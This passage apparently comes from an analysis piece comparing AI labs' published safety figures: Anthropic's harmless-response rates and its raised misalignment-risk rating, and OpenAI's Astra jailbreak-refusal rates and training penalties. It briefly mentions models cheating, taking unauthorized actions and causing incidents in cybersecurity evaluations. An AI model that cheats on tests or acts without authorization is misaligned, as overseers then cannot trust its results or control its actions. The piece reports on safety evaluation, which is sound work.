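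Anthropic's figures use a different measure, which is how often a model responds harmlessly to requests that break the usage policy. Claude Mythos Preview did so 97.84 per cent of the time, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of its system card. That was 1.4 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6, though the test categories had changed. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

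Any of these rates is hard to connect with the size of a penalty. OpenAI states that Astra's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, and that OpenAI didn't build training environments specifically to target the test with the planted services. It also trained the model to be careful with consequential actions and to follow rules about asking for confirmation. But the card's sections on training and alignment don't disclose how large the penalties were or how the trainer normalized and clipped them. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, and attributes the improvement only to "new training techniques".
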